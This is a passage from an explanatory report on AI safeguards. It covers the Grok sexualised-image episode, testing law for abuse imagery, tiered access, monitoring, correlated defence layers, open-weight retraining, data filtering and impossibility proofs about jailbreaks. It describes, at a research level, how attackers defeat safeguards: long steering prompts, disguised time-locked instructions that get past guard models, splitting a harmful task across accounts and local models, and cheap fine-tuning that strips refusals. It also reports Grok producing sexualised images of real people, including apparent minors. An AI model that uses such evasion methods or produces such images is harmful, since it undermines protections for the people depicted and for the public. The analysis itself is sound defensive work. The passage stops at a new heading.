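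The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, says that the company, since renamed SpaceXAI, blocked images of real people in revealing attire on the standalone service around the time the regulator opened its investigation in January. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters found the safeguards still let Grok produce sexualised images of people, even when users stated in their prompts that the subjects had not consented.

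### How many images

Two groups independently estimated the scale. Conger and colleagues took the total number of images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models. One model identified images that contained women, the other judged whether they were sexual, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million images, were sexual images of women.

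The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports results from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, the group classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, 101 of them probably of children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that gives about three million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children.

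Sampling error could shift the larger figure by only about 1% either way. The figure for children rests on 101 images, so sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could add further error. The group also has a legal dispute with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over earlier research and lost, though his appeal was pending in January. But its estimate for women, almost two million over eleven days, is close to the newspaper's figure for nine days.

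The definitions matter more than the sampling. CCDH's count of sexualised images included people in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the group did not examine the prompts or original photographs, or determine consent. Some of the three million images may therefore show the person who requested them, or someone who does not exist. A third study, Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed*, covered 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal attire in 53% of 20,000 images. About 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that count was not limited to sexualised images and relied on Google's Gemini to judge age, so it does not contradict CCDH's 0.5%.

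Removal was slow. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and that the image files stayed available at their direct URLs after the posts were gone.

### What regulators did about Grok

Authorities in several countries, including the UK, France, India, Malaysia, Australia and Brazil, opened investigations in January. In the UK, Ofcom examined how X had assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how moderators decided on those reports. By mid-October 2026, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but had not decided whether X broke the Online Safety Act. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe X did, it must issue a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision.

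Ofcom could not investigate the making of illegal images in the standalone Grok service because of gaps in how the Act covers chatbots, so it negotiated changes instead. SpaceXAI now blocks users with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images with the service, and has stopped its companion chatbots from holding sexually explicit conversations with UK users.

### Testing for images that are illegal to make

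The usual way to measure a safeguard is to attack it and count the failures. For child sexual abuse material, each failure would be a crime, because UK law prohibits making or possessing such images even if they are wholly synthetic. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that neither developers nor child-protection groups can therefore test a model directly, and that most companies have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods. A developer could, for example, check whether a filter blocks a list of forbidden prompts while the generator is switched off, but this would not show what the generator produces when the filter misses one. The value of b therefore remains unknown for one of the gravest harms.

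In November 2025, the UK government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorise a small number of AI developers and charities to run such tests under strict conditions. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the power would also cover checks for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The bill also contained measures to outlaw models designed specifically to make child abuse images. IWF's *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools’ ability* (2025) shows that reports of AI-generated abuse material had risen from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025.

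AISI helps the Home Office design the conditions, which must prevent leaks of the images, limit what testers may do and protect the testers' wellbeing. In December 2025, AISI published a safety protocol with Thorn, a child-safety organisation. The protocol is for companies that develop or host models, and it describes the reliable detection of abuse material in training data and outputs as an unsolved problem. AISI accepts that tests before release cannot fully prevent misuse, especially of open-weight models that offenders run on their own machines.

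The IWF, which expects to be one of the authorised testers, wants the law to go further. Its *AI-generated child sexual abuse* objects that the law permits testing but does not require it, and calls for mandatory assessment before any AI system goes on the market. The objection is strong, because a company that is free not to test can avoid learning how often its model fails.

### The European ban

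The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A provider violates the ban if its system is intended to generate such material. It also violates the ban if the system can foreseeably and reproducibly generate the material without significant technical modification, and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and correct misuse. Users violate the ban only if they use a system with the aim of making the material.

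The regulation's recitals, which explain its articles, list safeguards that could count, such as data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, output filters and abuse detection. These are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The EU is therefore asking for something like a statistical guarantee, but it does not name a rate. A provider may also struggle to demonstrate that its safeguards work against child abuse material if it has no lawful way to test them. According to the recitals, the ban should not stop legitimate red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), but this depends on the defences available under national law.

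The ban does not cover realistic images of partly undressed adults whose intimate parts are not visible. Many of the Grok bikini images in CCDH's three million would therefore probably be lawful under this rule, however humiliating.

The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the first day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Enforcement has started slowly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a report by Politico, cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites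 in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities responsible for acting against them.

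## Hosted and downloadable models: which safeguards can be kept in place

A company that hosts a language model on its own servers can check who is using it, keep records and change the safeguards quickly. If the company publishes the weights, whoever downloads them decides whether to do any of this. Image generators differ in the same way, so shutting down a website that digitally undresses people in photos does not stop someone who has a copy of the same generator on their laptop.

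### Different users, different restrictions

Under tiered access, the company handles dual-use requests by verifying some users and relaxing the safeguards for them, instead of judging the text of each request.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company at first gave Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted, only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. Anthropic also limits access by subject. Its planned programme for vetted biologists removes the biology and chemistry safeguards from Fable 5 but keeps the cyber ones.

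Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, who found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. The company then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, each of which must first meet security requirements. Security teams and life scientists can now also apply for access through two separate verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The security programme has three tiers, according to *Real-time cyber safeguards*, also from Anthropic. Businesses on the company's API or enterprise plan can apply for any tier, while individual and team subscribers are eligible for one, Defense Access. Reviewing code and patching known flaws don't require verification.

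OpenAI has a similar system for its cyber-capable models (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra normally declines nearly all requests for exploits, but it completes most of them under OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier.

Inside such a tier, the company relies on vetting to prevent much of the misuse that refusals and classifiers prevent elsewhere. Suppose it admits 1,000 organisations with 50 users each, and one user in 10,000 is dishonest or loses a password to a thief. Five malicious people would then have access to a model that rarely refuses requests. The flaws found through Glasswing are good evidence that defenders benefit from access, but they don't show how often vetting admits the wrong person.

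Verification also covers only what the company thought to check. On 12 June 2026, US export controls required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Verifying users is also difficult in biology, because a legitimate user may work at a small laboratory that no software company has heard of. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes tiered access to specialised biological tools, with guidance on risk levels, who counts as a legitimate user and how to verify them.

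A company can also let people use a model's results without letting them prompt the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) announced that the company's code-scanning product would run on Mythos 5. Customers select code to scan and receive a list of weaknesses with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but they cannot ask Mythos for an exploit.

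This prevents most jailbreaks, but some dual-use risk remains. Attackers can sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports and security patches, as Anthropic acknowledges in its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The scanner is meant for code the customer owns, so its safety depends partly on whether anyone can use it to scan code they don't own.

### Watching accounts, patching and paying for reports

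A guardrail that acts during a conversation has to decide within moments, but a company that keeps records can check the conversation again later with slower, more capable software. In 2025, Anthropic described a system in which classifiers block harmful uses in real time and more powerful offline classifiers search for jailbreaks that got through. When it launched Fable 5, the company began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on models of that class, partly to catch attacks that operate across many requests. OpenAI's account reviews for Astra serve the same purpose.

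Bans make a search for jailbreaks more expensive. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failed attempt gets the account banned with probability r. The attacker can expect to fail (1 − s)/s times before succeeding, so the expected number of accounts lost along the way is

r · (1 − s) / s

If one attempt in 1,000 works and 2% of failures lead to a ban, an attacker loses about 20 accounts before succeeding. This is a serious obstacle if each account requires a verified organisation, but a minor nuisance if it requires only an email address. Monitoring therefore works much better with identity checks than alone, though neither stops a user who copies a jailbreak that works the first time.

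Storing user data reduces privacy, and some business customers have contracts under which Anthropic stores none of their data. Anthropic is developing automated monitoring for these customers that runs on data kept in their own systems. Until it is ready, eligible members of the cyber programme who already had such contracts can keep them for Mythos 5.2. For now, Anthropic may therefore have no record of how some of the least restricted users use the model.

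Hosting also lets a developer patch a weakness for all users at once, as Anthropic did with a new classifier after the June report of a bypass. Bug bounties help developers find weaknesses before attackers use them. Participants in an external bounty for Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a brief testing window. An outside partner also tried harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. This is good evidence that the model resists people who copy known techniques, but weaker evidence that it resists those who invent new ones or work over a long conversation.

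Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It says it aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. This safeguard depends on the company continuing to monitor use. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An automated search usually needs many attempts, a pattern that account monitoring can catch even when no single message looks alarming.

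### Why layers help less than their product suggests

With this many safeguards in place, it is tempting to multiply their failure rates. Let m₁ be the share of harmful requests that the first layer misses, and let m₂ be the share that the second would miss if it saw all of them. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = m₁ · P(second misses | first misses)

If two layers of safeguards have miss rates m₁ and m₂, their combined miss rate is m₁ · m₂ only if they fail independently. Two layers that each miss 5% would then miss 0.25% together. If the second layer instead misses half of what the first one missed, the combined rate is 2.5%, ten times as high. The error from assuming independence grows with every layer.

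| Number of layers, each missing 5% alone | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if each new layer misses half of what reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 0.000625% | 0.625% |

The correlation needed for this is not extreme. If ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses, then

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

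If both miss rates are 5%, a joint miss rate of 2.5% corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.47. Two classifiers' misses could easily be that correlated if the same team trained both on the same synthetic attacks, since a type of disguised attack absent from the training data may get past both. A request in an unusual language or format can get past both refusal training and a text classifier for much the same reason.

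The 5% is an average over a set of test attacks. An attacker who finds a request that passes both layers will send it again, and both layers may miss it nearly every time.

Developers can measure the overlap by running the second layer on the attacks that get past the first, but a good first layer leaves few attacks to study. Out of 1,000 test attacks, 50 would get past a layer that misses 5%. If the second layer missed 25 of those, the estimated overlap would be 50%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Developers that report only each layer's separate miss rate omit the overlap, which is the most important figure.

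Layers that use different information should be less likely to fail together. Clever wording doesn't help someone forge a document or steal a password to get past an identity check, and monitoring uses a history that a single-message filter lacks. But a tier for vetted users deliberately links some of these layers. The company also relaxes the classifiers for anyone who passes the identity check, so one vetting mistake weakens several safeguards at once.

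### Tasks split into harmless parts

Every check described so far looks for something that a policy forbids, but some harmful projects may never produce it. Even if every model follows its policy perfectly, a person can divide a harmful task into routine questions, ask them in separate sessions or of separate companies, and combine the answers without a model's help.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, formalise this as information leakage. They ask how much a set of answers helps someone infer the answer to a forbidden question, instead of asking whether any one answer breaks a rule. A simplified version of the idea uses a as the correct answer to the forbidden question and r₁ to rₖ as the model's replies to permitted ones:

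leakage = log₂ [ P(a | r₁, …, rₖ) / P(a) ]

The fraction compares the probability the attacker assigns to the correct answer after seeing the replies with the probability before. Suppose there are 1,024 equally plausible ways to carry out some step and only one works. If each permitted reply rules out half of the remaining options, it leaks one bit, and ten such replies take the attacker from a 1 in 1,024 chance to certainty. A filter that blocks any reply leaking more than three bits would allow all ten.

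A host could in principle cap the total harmful information its model reveals to each account. To do so, it would have to estimate what each user already knows and which forbidden question they are trying to answer, and nobody can do either reliably. Students and researchers would also use up their allowance through legitimate work. Even a perfect cap would cover only one company's accounts, so a person with accounts at three companies would have three allowances.

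The 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lets Anthropic connect requests that look harmless on their own, but it is less useful against a project that lasts longer than a month or moves between accounts. No company sees what users ask a model running on their own computers, so an attacker could give the suspicious parts of a task to a local model and bring only the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a hosted one. Scanning products like Anthropic's limit this better than open-ended chat does, because customers cannot use them to ask arbitrary questions.

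### What happens to safeguards after a download

With an open-weight model, every guardrail outside the weights is optional. The developer can publish a classifier with the model, and a responsible business may well install it, but somebody with bad intentions will leave it out. The developer also has no user accounts to monitor or ban, and a patched version protects only the people who switch to it.

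A downloaded model keeps its safety alignment, but further training can remove it. Six small updates undid most refusals in the Llama model discussed earlier. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods have had little success in making language models withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. EleutherAI, a research group that took part in the study, concludes in a blog post of the same name that refusal training and input filters could plausibly work only when people use the model through an interface that its developer monitors.

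AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Restricting a hosted model's cyber skills may give defenders only a few months before everyone can get similar skills without restrictions. Anthropic describes Glasswing in roughly these terms, as time to find and fix flaws before attackers have comparable models. Competitors can also catch up faster by distilling hosted models, which Anthropic tries to block partly because the resulting models might lack safeguards.

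### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a downloader can remove any safeguards added to a finished model, developers can instead keep dangerous material out of its training data. They run a classifier over the pretraining data, discard documents on the dangerous subject and train the model from scratch on the rest.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. The model's score on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, and it kept its useful abilities. The 33% applies only to the margin above random guessing, so the overall score fell by less. For example, if guessing scores 25% and an unfiltered model scores 40%, cutting that margin by a third leaves a score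 of 35%.

O'Brien and colleagues found that data filtering withstood hostile retraining far longer than refusal training did. Their 6.9-billion-parameter model took up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of retraining to recover its lost performance, according to a summary in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). O'Brien's co-author Stephen Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

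Filtering training data can raise a model's resistance to retraining from a few dozen steps to 10,000. That is a large relative improvement, but a full retraining run of this kind is still inexpensive. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that it takes about ten hours on a high-end graphics processor, or roughly $50. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable set of documents and knows how to train a model, which rules out many people. Even without retraining, however, a model that never learned a subject may still be able to use a document about it that someone supplies in the prompt.

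### The protein study of October 2026

Maiwald and colleagues at AISI, Oxford and other institutions tested data filtering on protein language models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot learns from text, by predicting parts hidden during training. They help to design medicines and could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers typically release them as open weights and usually rely on data filtering as the safeguard. Evo 2, for example, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

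The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on the full data and on versions with different sets of viral proteins removed. It compared how well the models predicted hidden amino acids, the effects of mutations, and which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

Removing viral proteins from the training data selectively weakened predictions about viral proteins, and the effect was more selective in larger models. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models' predictions of the effects of viral mutations improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models' did (95% confidence interval 13 to 60%). Their predictions for non-viral proteins improved 99% as much.

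The effect of filtering differed greatly between viruses. In the largest model, most of the loss in performance was on one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. This was the only family for which the team could be confident that filtering had made mutation predictions worse. For the family that includes influenza, the change was close to zero. The unfiltered models were already weak on many viruses, so filtering could not make them much worse there.

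Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. Even the most expensive case took only 12 to 20 hours on an H100, a common data-centre processor, and cost $47 to $79. The computation needed grew with model size. If the cost rose only in proportion to size, retraining a model 100 times larger would cost about $8,000, though Maiwald and colleagues suggest that computation could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Retraining on permitted data also recovered some performance. After learning only from laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, the filtered 3-billion-parameter model closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered one on viral mutations.

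The team trained each model once, used a single architecture and measured prediction skill, not the ability to cause harm. The cost also excludes finding the data, though most viral sequences are public. More encouragingly, removing some viral families from the data had little effect on the models' performance on others, which suggests that a model needs data on a particular family to perform well on it. Restricting access to the most dangerous sequences might therefore protect against retraining as well. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, published by Scale, also found that fine-tuning can quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases. But it reports that this knowledge generalises more broadly, and that simple probes can detect dual-use signals already present in filtered models.

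Developers can also pretrain the network so that knowledge of a dangerous subject collects in a small group of parameters, then delete those parameters before release. One training run produces two models, a full version for vetted users and a reduced one for everybody else, which would suit a company that already has access tiers.

AI coding agents may make access controls on biological tools less effective. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn that these agents could help people modify restricted tools or build their own. If an agent can reconstruct a tool from the paper that describes it, withholding the tool's weights offers less protection.

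### Whether to release the weights

The main argument against releasing a highly capable model for download is that the release can't be undone. A host that misjudges a risk can tighten a classifier the same day, but a developer can do nothing about copies that have already been downloaded. The mistake may not become apparent until someone finds a better way to use the model. Filtering the training data reduces what a novice can get from the model but does little to stop a funded group that has the right data.

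Open release benefits safety as well as business. At a November 2024 meeting described by François and colleagues, more than 45 researchers and practitioners argued that open weights allow independent scrutiny, let many groups build their own safeguards, and give communities outside the large companies a say in what counts as harmful. Mozilla, a long-standing supporter of open software, co-hosted and co-funded the meeting, so support for open release was to be expected. But the point about scrutiny is easy to confirm. Researchers used open-weight models to count harmful answers across 10,000 samples, to show that refusals depend on the first few tokens, and to detect a coming refusal from a network's internal activity. Outsiders could not have done most of that work through a commercial chatbot.

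François and colleagues also quote the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which says most security experts believe that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who will often get such tools anyway. The comparison is reasonable for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can fix it, but it applies poorly to biology because nobody can patch the human immune system.

Control over a hosted model can also harm the people who depend on it. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 because of one government's decision, customers worldwide lost access for nearly three weeks. A hospital or security team running an open model on its own machines would not have been affected. Developers who hold the weights also avoid unannounced updates that change how a model behaves.

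Some benefits of open weights do not require releasing the most capable model as soon as it is finished. A developer could release the weights of its older or smaller models and host the newest one, giving outside researchers deeper access to it under contract. The case for open weights is strong for many everyday uses, because a model that adds almost no risk does not need safeguards that a downloader could remove. But if a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, neither filtering nor refusal training yet protects against a determined downloader with a few hundred dollars to spend.

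## What can be proved: impossibility results and certificates

When testers break a classifier or retrain an open-weight model to comply with harmful requests, they may have found a flaw that a better safeguard would not have. A proof can settle questions that such tests leave open. Since 2023, several researchers have published theorems that they present as fundamental limits on alignment or filtering. Others have published certificates, which are proved bounds of limited scope.

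The claim that every aligned model has a prompt that defeats it is far stronger than the claim that some model accepts harmful prompts that a weak filter cannot recognise, though a headline could shorten both to "jailbreaks are inevitable". Even the stronger claim would rule out only a guarantee that no prompt will ever defeat the model. A model with one bad prompt among trillions fails that standard but may still be very safe in use.

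### How a rare component takes over

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text. One component, P₋, behaves badly and the other, P₊, behaves well. The model's probability of producing a text s is

P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)

Here α is the weight of the bad component before anyone types a prompt. Safety alignment makes α small.

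A prompt changes the weights in the same way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. After the prompt s, the odds that the model continues like P₋ and not like P₊ are

[α / (1 − α)] · [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

If the bad component is more likely than the good one to produce the text of the prompt, the second factor is greater than 1 and the odds rise. Suppose each sentence adds β nats of evidence, meaning that it is e^β times as likely under P₋ as under P₊. After n sentences, the odds are

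[α / (1 − α)] · e^(βn)

The odds of the bad component grow exponentially with the length of the prompt and become even when the number of sentences, n, is about ln(1/α)/β. If α is one in a million and each sentence adds 1 nat, 14 sentences are enough. The bad component has about 2% of the weight after ten sentences and 99.8% after twenty. If it were initially a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only seven more sentences.

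The theorem itself uses a score for each sentence, from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. Let γ be a negative number that the bad component's average score never exceeds, whatever the prompt. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and that its length need be no more than

(1/β) · [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

sentences. With the same α and β as before and ε = 0.1, that is about 18 sentences.

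Some common defences lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but do not change the conclusion. If the system draws n answers and returns the best-behaved one, the bound grows by ln(n)/β, so choosing among 1,000 answers adds only seven sentences when β is 1 nat per sentence. A fixed opening instruction to behave well raises the bound by an amount roughly proportional to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker needs more text to outweigh them.

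### Whether real models fit the mixture

Any probability distribution can be written as a mixture of two, so the mixture alone assumes very little. The strong assumption is that the components stay separable. P₋ has to behave badly after every prompt, and each further sentence drawn from it has to supply more than β nats on average, however long the prompt is.

If a model's query-risk never exceeds 1% on any prompt, no mixture can meet these conditions for that model, because the theorem would then imply that some prompt raises its risk above 1%. The theorem therefore rules out such a low risk only for models with a separable bad component, and leaves open whether any other model can achieve it.

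The evidence that real models have such components is suggestive. Nobody knows how to extract them, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a Llama 2 chat model to behave badly and used it in place of P₋. They estimated that ln(1/α) was between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20, so the example of 1 nat per sentence is cautious. The original model began to behave badly after about three sentences. But the behaviours were traits and opinions, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and a model that adopts these will not necessarily give correct instructions for a weapon. The theorem also covers only the next sentence of the answer, and useful instructions are much longer.

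The basic theorem puts no limit on prompt length. This matters little for modern models, which accept far more than the 18 sentences in the example, but an operator could try to block the attack by capping prompt length. In the example, a cap of ten sentences would hold the bad component to 2%. The cap would also stop people from submitting long documents, and an attack might still succeed within it, because the bound is only an upper limit on the prompt length needed.

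The theorem also requires α to be greater than zero, so it would not apply if training removed a behaviour completely, but RLHF only makes the behaviour less probable. The theorem covers the model and not the system around it, so its conclusion need not hold for a system with guardrails. An output filter can return nothing when all n answers are bad, whereas choosing the best of them still returns a bad one.

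Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times as high in the chat model as in its pretrained version. They suggest, as an open conjecture, that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out. If training cut α from one in 100 to one in 100 million but raised β from 1 to 5, the length needed for even odds would fall from 4.6 sentences to 3.7.

The paper's main claim is that alignment is unsafe against hostile prompts if it reduces a behaviour without removing it. The proof supports this for models that contain a separable bad component. Experiments are needed to determine whether commercial models contain one.

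### A version based on the space of answers

Su and colleagues, who argued that pretrained models reproduce the harmful behaviour in their training text, also proved a theorem about jailbreaks that does not divide the model into components. They fix a harmful subject and list the n answers that a model might give, of which h are harmful. They represent the model's response to a prompt as a point whose n coordinates are the probabilities of those answers. They count the model as jailbroken if the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p, since an attacker would then need about 1/p attempts to get a harmful answer.

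The attacker can change the wording of the request but not its subject, and this moves the point by a distance of up to ε. Some points lie so deep in the safe region that a move of ε cannot reach the harmful one. Draw an aligned model at random from those that training might have produced. The chance that the attacker can jailbreak it is at least

1 − g · [1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a is roughly

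(h − 1 − (n − 1)p) / √((n − 1)p(1 − p))

The term in square brackets is approximately the share of the whole space that the attacker cannot reach. The factor g compares the density of aligned models in that region with the density they would have if training scattered them evenly.

Suppose there are 1,001 possible answers, of which 101 are harmful, and p is 10%. Then a is 0. If ε is 0.05, about 5.7% of the space is out of reach. When g is 1, the attacker succeeds against at least 94% of models. When g is 10, the bound falls to 43%, and once g exceeds about 18, the bound is negative and gives no information.

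The purpose of safety training is to make g large by concentrating models where attackers cannot reach them. Su and colleagues argue that the harmful texts on a subject far outnumber the safe replies people could write, which makes the safe region small. That is plausible, but training could still put nearly every model inside that region, because a model can learn to give one short refusal almost every time.

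The theorem titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable" is proved only under the stated condition that aligned models do not concentrate in an extremely safe area, so the proof does not support the unconditional claim in the title. The proof also takes ε as given, so it cannot show how far a real attacker can move a real model. The framework may not fully cover multi-turn conversations.

### Filters weaker than the model

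Guard models usually have far fewer parameters than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (ICLR 2026) that this difference can matter however well the developer trains the guard model.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In one kind, the solver must find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by N, the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the solver has to square a number t times in a row. Extra processors do not help, because each squaring uses the result of the previous one.

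With r = 2, N = 77 and t = 10, ten squarings give the answer 16. The puzzle's creator can take a shortcut because they know that 77 = 7 × 11. The exponent 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6 × 10, and 2⁴ is 16. When t and N are large, everyone else needs far longer than the creator, who can still find the answer quickly.

Ball and colleagues prove that, for any source of sufficiently varied harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The proof hides a locked instruction in word choices that look random, and only the model runs long enough to unlock it. This result holds only if time-lock puzzles exist, which nobody has proved, though cryptographers regard it as a reasonable assumption.

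The theorem is limited by the words "there is a model". Ball and colleagues construct one with a special mode for finding and solving puzzles. They argue that one example is enough, because an outside body that cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works for every model. This is a good argument against a regulator relying on a single universal filter, but a much weaker one against a developer building a filter for one known model, because the theorem does not show that ordinary training produces such a mode. In small experiments, disguised requests inspired by the proof got past two widely used guard models more often than plain jailbreaks did in most cases. These results show that the guard models had weaknesses, but a better filter might still catch the same requests.

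A second theorem covers output filters, including ones that run for longer than the model. Its proof constructs both a model and a measure of harm, chosen so that the harm becomes apparent only after someone downstream uses more computation than the filter can use. Ball and colleagues accept that filtering is easy when an output is plainly harmful, so the theorem has little bearing on a readable recipe for a poison. It is more relevant to something like a complex business plan whose bad effects appear later.

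A filter that rewrites prompts can fail in the same way. The proof covers any class of edits that some watermark, a hidden statistical mark in text, can survive. It does not cover a filter that changes the text heavily enough to destroy the mark, but such a filter may also lose the meaning of the user's request.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals and at least as many resources as capability does. The claim about internals is consistent with the theorems, which do not rule out probes that read a model's activations. The claim about resources is too strong, because the theorems compare worst-case computing time and do not show that a company has to spend as much on safety as on training.

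### An argument from Gödel

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), a scientist at NIST, criticises Wolf and colleagues for relying on strong assumptions and offers a proof that assumes only that AI systems compute. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May (Vassilev, 2026), and NIST announced in a June news release that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

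The proof adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that concerns the length of computer programs. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a string without any pattern needs a program about as long as itself. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one string. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt gives a longer one. Some forbidden prompt x must therefore need a program of more than n bits, which makes this statement true:

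T = "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits"

Suppose a sound checker could verify a proof of T for some x. A program could then search all pairs of forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and print the x from that pair. This program needs a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ n bits to store n. If n is a million and the fixed part takes 10,000 bits, the program is about 10,020 bits long. But it would print a string that, according to T, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. Because of this contradiction, a sound checker can never verify T when n is large enough.

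The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, whereas a guardrail only has to decide whether x is harmful. For example, a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" forbids infinitely many prompts, so the argument applies, and some true statements about the length of programs that output those prompts cannot be proved. Yet a simple text search recognises every forbidden prompt without error. The search in Vassilev's proof also goes through the forbidden prompts in order of length, which requires a program that can already tell them from permitted ones.

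The preprint has a separate theorem for real models, which accept only prompts of limited length. The theorem promises a truth that the checker cannot prove, but in one of its two cases T is false, and the preprint still counts the checker's failure to prove T as success. Because the length limit makes the number of prompts finite, a table with the right verdict for each one is logically possible, though too large for any computer to store.

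The proof does not establish the headline claim, though the claim may still be true. NIST advises continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. The record of past jailbreaks alone makes this advice sensible. Vassilev told NIST that the aim is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have.

None of the four impossibility arguments shows how much a jailbreak costs. Wolf and colleagues bound the length of a prompt but not how hard it is to find. Su and colleagues assume that the attacker can already search within a distance ε, while Ball and colleagues supply a model built to unlock the hidden instruction. Vassilev notes that his proof does not show how to construct an attack. Developers therefore still have to measure the cost of a jailbreak.

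### Erase-and-check

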